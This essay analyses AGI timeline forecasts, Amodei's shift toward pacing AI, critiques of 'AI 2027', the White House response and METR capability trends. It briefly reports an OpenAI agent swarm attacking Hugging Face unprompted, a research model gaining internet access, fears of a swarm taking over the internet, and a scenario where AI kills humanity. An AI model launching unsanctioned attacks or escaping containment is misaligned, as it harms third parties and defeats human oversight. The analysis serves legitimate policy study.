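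The effect on opponents is harder to predict. If the 2012 experiments on speed limits apply to AI, the same confident statement from an executive could calm opponents who believe it and provoke those who think somebody might still stop AGI.

### Reasons to give a date anyway

Many forecasters speak because they think the public has a right to know. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the first step was for people close to AI "to simply tell the truth". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that companies test models weeks before releasing them and see early results from later ones, so they often warn about progress that outsiders cannot observe. An executive who expected AGI in two years and said nothing would leave everyone else planning with outdated information.

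Preparation also takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison fits some recent laws, such as Europe's rules on gene-edited plants, which will apply five years after the Commission proposed them. A government that waited for AGI before drafting a law could be years late.

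A date may also help people grasp how fast AI is changing. Trippenbach and colleagues list people's tendency to misjudge exponential growth among the reasons that warnings about AI fail. It is easier to compare 2028 with the year your child leaves school than to work out what a doubling every few months implies for your job.

Advocates hope that short timelines will create pressure for rules. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government to develop tools for slowing AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The government did not yet have such tools, so the request makes sense only if there is still time to create them.

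Critics suspect that the warnings are advertising. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published his January essay, and calls the essay a pitch deck. The timing is weak evidence, because investors in a deal of that size were probably negotiating before the essay appeared and could also look at Anthropic's sales. But an executive's claim that his product will soon outperform Nobel Prize winners attracts investors whether he sounds pleased or frightened, which is a reason to ask for evidence that does not depend on his word.

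### "AI 2027" and its revisions

"AI 2027" is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, its main author, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. In the scenario, an invented American company automates its own programming in early 2027, uses the result to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and its AI kills humanity, and another in which the company slows down and people survive.

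AI 2027 was named for the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of AGI, not the year by which they thought it more likely than not. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and each of the next eight years 10 percent, 2027 is the most likely single year, but the cumulative chance does not reach 50 percent until the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's own date for an even chance was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was later, but most readers remembered the year in the title.

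Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The next month the group published a new model that forecast the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Progress then sped up, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

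Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and because the group published its definition and model, readers can follow the changes and outsiders could find mistakes. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal examined one version of the original model, in which the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit within five years, because 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The task length therefore reaches infinity by then, even if the first AI could only manage tasks lasting a second. This meant that the result depended much more on the assumed speedup than on measurements of real AI. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model.

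Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that *AI 2027* made a frightening future more likely by making it seem unavoidable and obscuring the points at which people could change it. This is partly unfair, because the scenario has two endings, but they diverge only in late 2027, when a handful of people are already making the decisions. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will take decades to reorganise work around AI, however quickly laboratories improve it. If they are right, even a correct date for AGI would be a poor guide to when most people's lives will change.

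### Katja Grace on slowing down

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, thought that many people worried about AI had accepted its inevitability too easily. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she observed that people who feared a catastrophic machine often planned to build a safer one first, and paid little attention to the option of nobody building the dangerous one. In his notes on the essay, the software researcher Andy Matuschak highlights her complaint that people applied a double standard when they hoped to create something like a god but dismissed slowing its creation as too difficult.

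Her argument is compatible with short timelines. A person can expect AGI within three years if nobody intervenes and still think that intervention might delay it by ten years. A short timeline makes slowing down more urgent but leaves less time to arrange it.

Grace (2023) also disputed the race argument in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but she argued that the winner of a race to build advanced AI might be the AI itself. She compared the companies to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore, where anyone who runs may drown them all. The comparison assumes that all the companies believe racing is dangerous. A company that thinks racing is safe, or that only its rivals' work is dangerous, will still race.

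### How Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI

Amodei's position on whether AI is inevitable changed between two essays. In October 2024 he wrote that the development of AI seemed inevitable unless the risks derailed it. In April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called progress "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". He added that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", by changing the order in which companies build things and what they use them for.

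Amodei went furthest in January 2026, when he called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the method for building powerful AI was simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody had a way to enforce an agreement. He thought powerful AI had probably become inevitable when people invented the transistor, or perhaps when they learned to control fire. The most he could imagine was "a slight moderation", in which democracies denied their rivals chips for a few years and used some of the lead to develop AI more carefully.

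In the same essay he criticised people who thought doom was inevitable, calling this "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He did not ask whether the belief that nobody can slow AI might also be self-fulfilling. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made a similar complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He agreed with Amodei about restricting chips, but objected that Amodei had committed himself to racing by saying that others would go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz said he broadly agreed on this with Kokotajlo, the best-known forecaster of short timelines, who also criticised treating the race as settled.

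Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster because companies were using it to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though no one had asked the agents to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

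He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He immediately committed Anthropic to letting the evaluators in. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting, but that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI.

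That is a reasonable argument about when to slow down, but it differs from the one he made in January, which would have applied at any time. By September, competition, the value of AI and the difficulty of enforcing a treaty had not changed much, but by his own account his view of the danger had. So his claim that a slowdown was impossible seems to have depended partly on how much he thought one was worth.

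Altman responded that OpenAI would welcome a slower pace, according to ABC News' *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026), and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, also supported the idea. In January Amodei had assumed that rivals would press on if one company held back. Altman's and Musk's replies suggest that he had underestimated how many rivals would at least consider slowing down, though they don't refute him, since agreeing in public is easy.

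The political scientist David Karpf welcomed the admission that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may gain from a rule that slows everyone down. Karpf concluded that Amodei should not set the terms of a slowdown, but not that a slowdown was wrong.

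In November Amodei narrowed his position again, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies had to slow down enough to proceed safely. He called for a law requiring audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore treats the arrival of powerful AI as nearly certain but its speed as a choice, whereas in January he had treated both as largely fixed.

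### The White House reply

Within two days, President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He relied on the race argument. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

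On 29 September Trump had lunch with Amodei, Musk and other technology executives. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, quote him as promising never to stifle AI's growth and adding, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." His promise makes sense only if he could stifle it. By "can't" he seems to have meant that slowing down would do the United States too much harm, a judgement that Congress or a later president could make differently.

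Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that day. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), though Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents.

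The executives' warnings may have had some effect despite the administration's refusal, since the accord came less than three weeks later. But the warnings did not produce the government support that Amodei said companies would need before they could legally agree on some limits. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was too divided to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident.

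### Whether admitting danger frightens people

Companies that speak more candidly about AI's dangers may alarm the public. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, takes this view in the title of his essay *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026), published two days after Amodei's. Gardels welcomes a slowdown but doubts that companies can develop and enforce safeguards good enough to keep AI under human control. He recalls former Google head Eric Schmidt's advice to unplug AI agents when they begin to communicate in ways nobody understands.

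Gardels writes that Amodei acknowledged that people were losing control of the newest models. Amodei had said, more cautiously, that unchecked progress in AI could outrun people's ability to control it. Gardels's version is more alarming, so some of the anxiety may come from how other people repeat a warning.

Two polls found that about as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in late September, two weeks after Amodei's essay, as in February. But they asked different questions, and neither measured anxiety. Even if candour raises anxiety, that would be a poor reason for a company to hide a danger it believes in. If people are calm only because they don't know about the danger, that calm would probably end with the first serious accident, much as British trust in food regulators did after the beef crisis.

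### OpenAI's pauses

Companies can evidently stop some of their own work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can now halt a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

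OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These decisions contradict the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping. OpenAI stopped while it had powerful rivals, and no law required it to. The decisions are much weaker evidence about a long halt, because rivals gain so little during a short pause. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that the length of software task the models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a rival kept working, its models could complete tasks about 7 percent longer after an 11-day pause and ten times as long after a year's pause.

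This calculation assumes that the paused company makes no progress and that its rival does not pause for the same reason. Even so, it shows why an 11-day pause differs from a year-long one. During 11 days, a company keeps its staff, customers and investors, and everyone knows that work will resume. Over a year, researchers might leave for competitors, and the company would still have to pay for idle data centres. To pause for that long, it would probably need an agreement with its rivals and some way to check that they were keeping it.

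The biologists' pause of 1974 lasted about seven months, but it covered only some experiments and involved few companies. OpenAI's pauses were also a response to faults it had its own reasons to fix. A better test would be for several companies to hold back a model that worked well and that customers wanted.

### Rewriting "AGI will arrive by 2028"

Someone who expects AGI soon can say so without calling it inevitable, by making a conditional forecast, which states the choices and circumstances on which it depends. Take the sentence "AGI will arrive by 2028." A forecaster might replace it with the following, in which the numbers are only illustrations:

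"There is a 40 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, some AI system will be able to do 95 percent of the tasks that American employees do entirely on a computer, as well as an experienced employee and at no greater cost. This assumes that the total computing power of AI chips at least doubles each year, that spending on data centres stays above its 2026 level, and that no government halts the training of advanced models for more than six months. If any of these assumptions fails, the chance is 10 percent."

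The table shows what a listener can do with each version.

| Listener's question | "AGI will arrive by 2028" | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI? | The speaker can decide afterwards | Testers can try a random sample of office tasks |
| What is the deadline? | The start or the end of 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| How sure is the speaker? | Apparently certain | 40 percent, or 10 percent if an assumption fails |
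| Does it depend on computing power? | Unstated | Chip sales show whether capacity doubled |
| Does it depend on investment? | Unstated | Company accounts show what they spent |
| Could a law change it? | Apparently not | A long halt would cut the chance by 30 points |

Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the deadline at 40 percent if all the assumptions hold and 10 percent if they don't, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they will hold. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 percent. A listener who accepts the first two figures but expects investors to lose patience might put the chance that the assumptions hold at 50 percent, which lowers the overall chance to 25 percent. Both can then see that they disagree about funding rather than the technology.

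The last row of the table shows the difference between a short timeline and an inevitability claim. To claim that AGI will arrive by 2028 whatever people choose, a forecaster would have to put the probability near 100 percent whether or not development is halted. Few people who say simply that AGI will arrive by 2028 would defend that estimate.

Forecasts of AGI can vary widely with how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation fully. That question sounds almost the same, but the combined forecast put the even chance at 2116, 69 years later.

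Conditional forecasts have drawbacks. Journalists may print the 40 percent and leave out the rest. A forecaster who turns out to be wrong can blame a failed assumption, so the assumptions should be few and easy to check. Careful wording may also persuade fewer people to act. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician who called the future of AI uncertain made people slightly less willing to sign a petition. A 40 percent chance that a rival will soon have AGI is also enough to alarm military leaders, so a conditional forecast would do little to calm a race.

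### When the date passes

A forecaster who states a date without a probability risks losing the public's trust when the date passes. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had not delivered what its supporters had promised, and the government cut most of its funding. Researchers had made other mistakes, but Lighthill could compare their results with their promises.

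Critics may call a forecast wrong before its date arrives. In August 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, said that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong because no company had raced ahead of the others towards AGI. "AI 2027" had placed its decisive events two years later, but a reader who knew only that some people had predicted a sudden takeoff could easily have thought Sacks was right.

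Vague forecasts also lead to arguments that nobody can settle. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later it was doing so for some teams at Anthropic but not for programmers in general, and people judged the forecast right or wrong depending on which group they thought he meant. In June 2026 he wrote that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies. He was right about the trend, but he could have avoided much of the dispute by saying whose code he meant.

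In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI, able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". He did not say that it had met Anthropic's full definition of powerful AI, which also includes being able to work on its own for weeks.

### Mistaking a real trend for rhetoric

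People who have heard many failed predictions may wrongly dismiss a trend because companies profit from it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Readers can share his doubts about extinction and still accept that AI is improving as fast as the industry says, because people outside the industry have measured its progress.

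METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. METR found in March 2025 that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Critics objected that the tasks were mostly software problems with clear answers, and that the trend might not continue.

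Extending the trend would have predicted about seven hours by November 2026, twenty months later. METR reported up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published that month. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to newer, harder tasks, but the extrapolation that had looked like hype was too low by a factor of almost four. The critics were right that the trend might not continue, but the change was an acceleration.

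In 1998, Odlyzko checked the claim about internet traffic in the same way and found it false. In both cases, the measurements were a better guide to whether the claim was true than the motives of the people making it.

Predicting a date for AGI from the trend requires choosing a time horizon that counts as AGI. If the threshold is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, AI would need a little over six doublings to reach it from 27 hours. It would get there in autumn 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 at the older rate of seven months. A model that could do such a project half the time might still be bad at work that is hard to score, although METR finds improvement there too.

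Both dates also assume that companies can keep finding enough money, chips and electricity. American officials made the same kind of assumption about nuclear power in 1972, when they projected that a short boom in reactor orders would continue. The progress measured in AI so far is a good reason to prepare for the earlier date. But a speed limit of the kind Amodei now proposes would make that date later if it worked.
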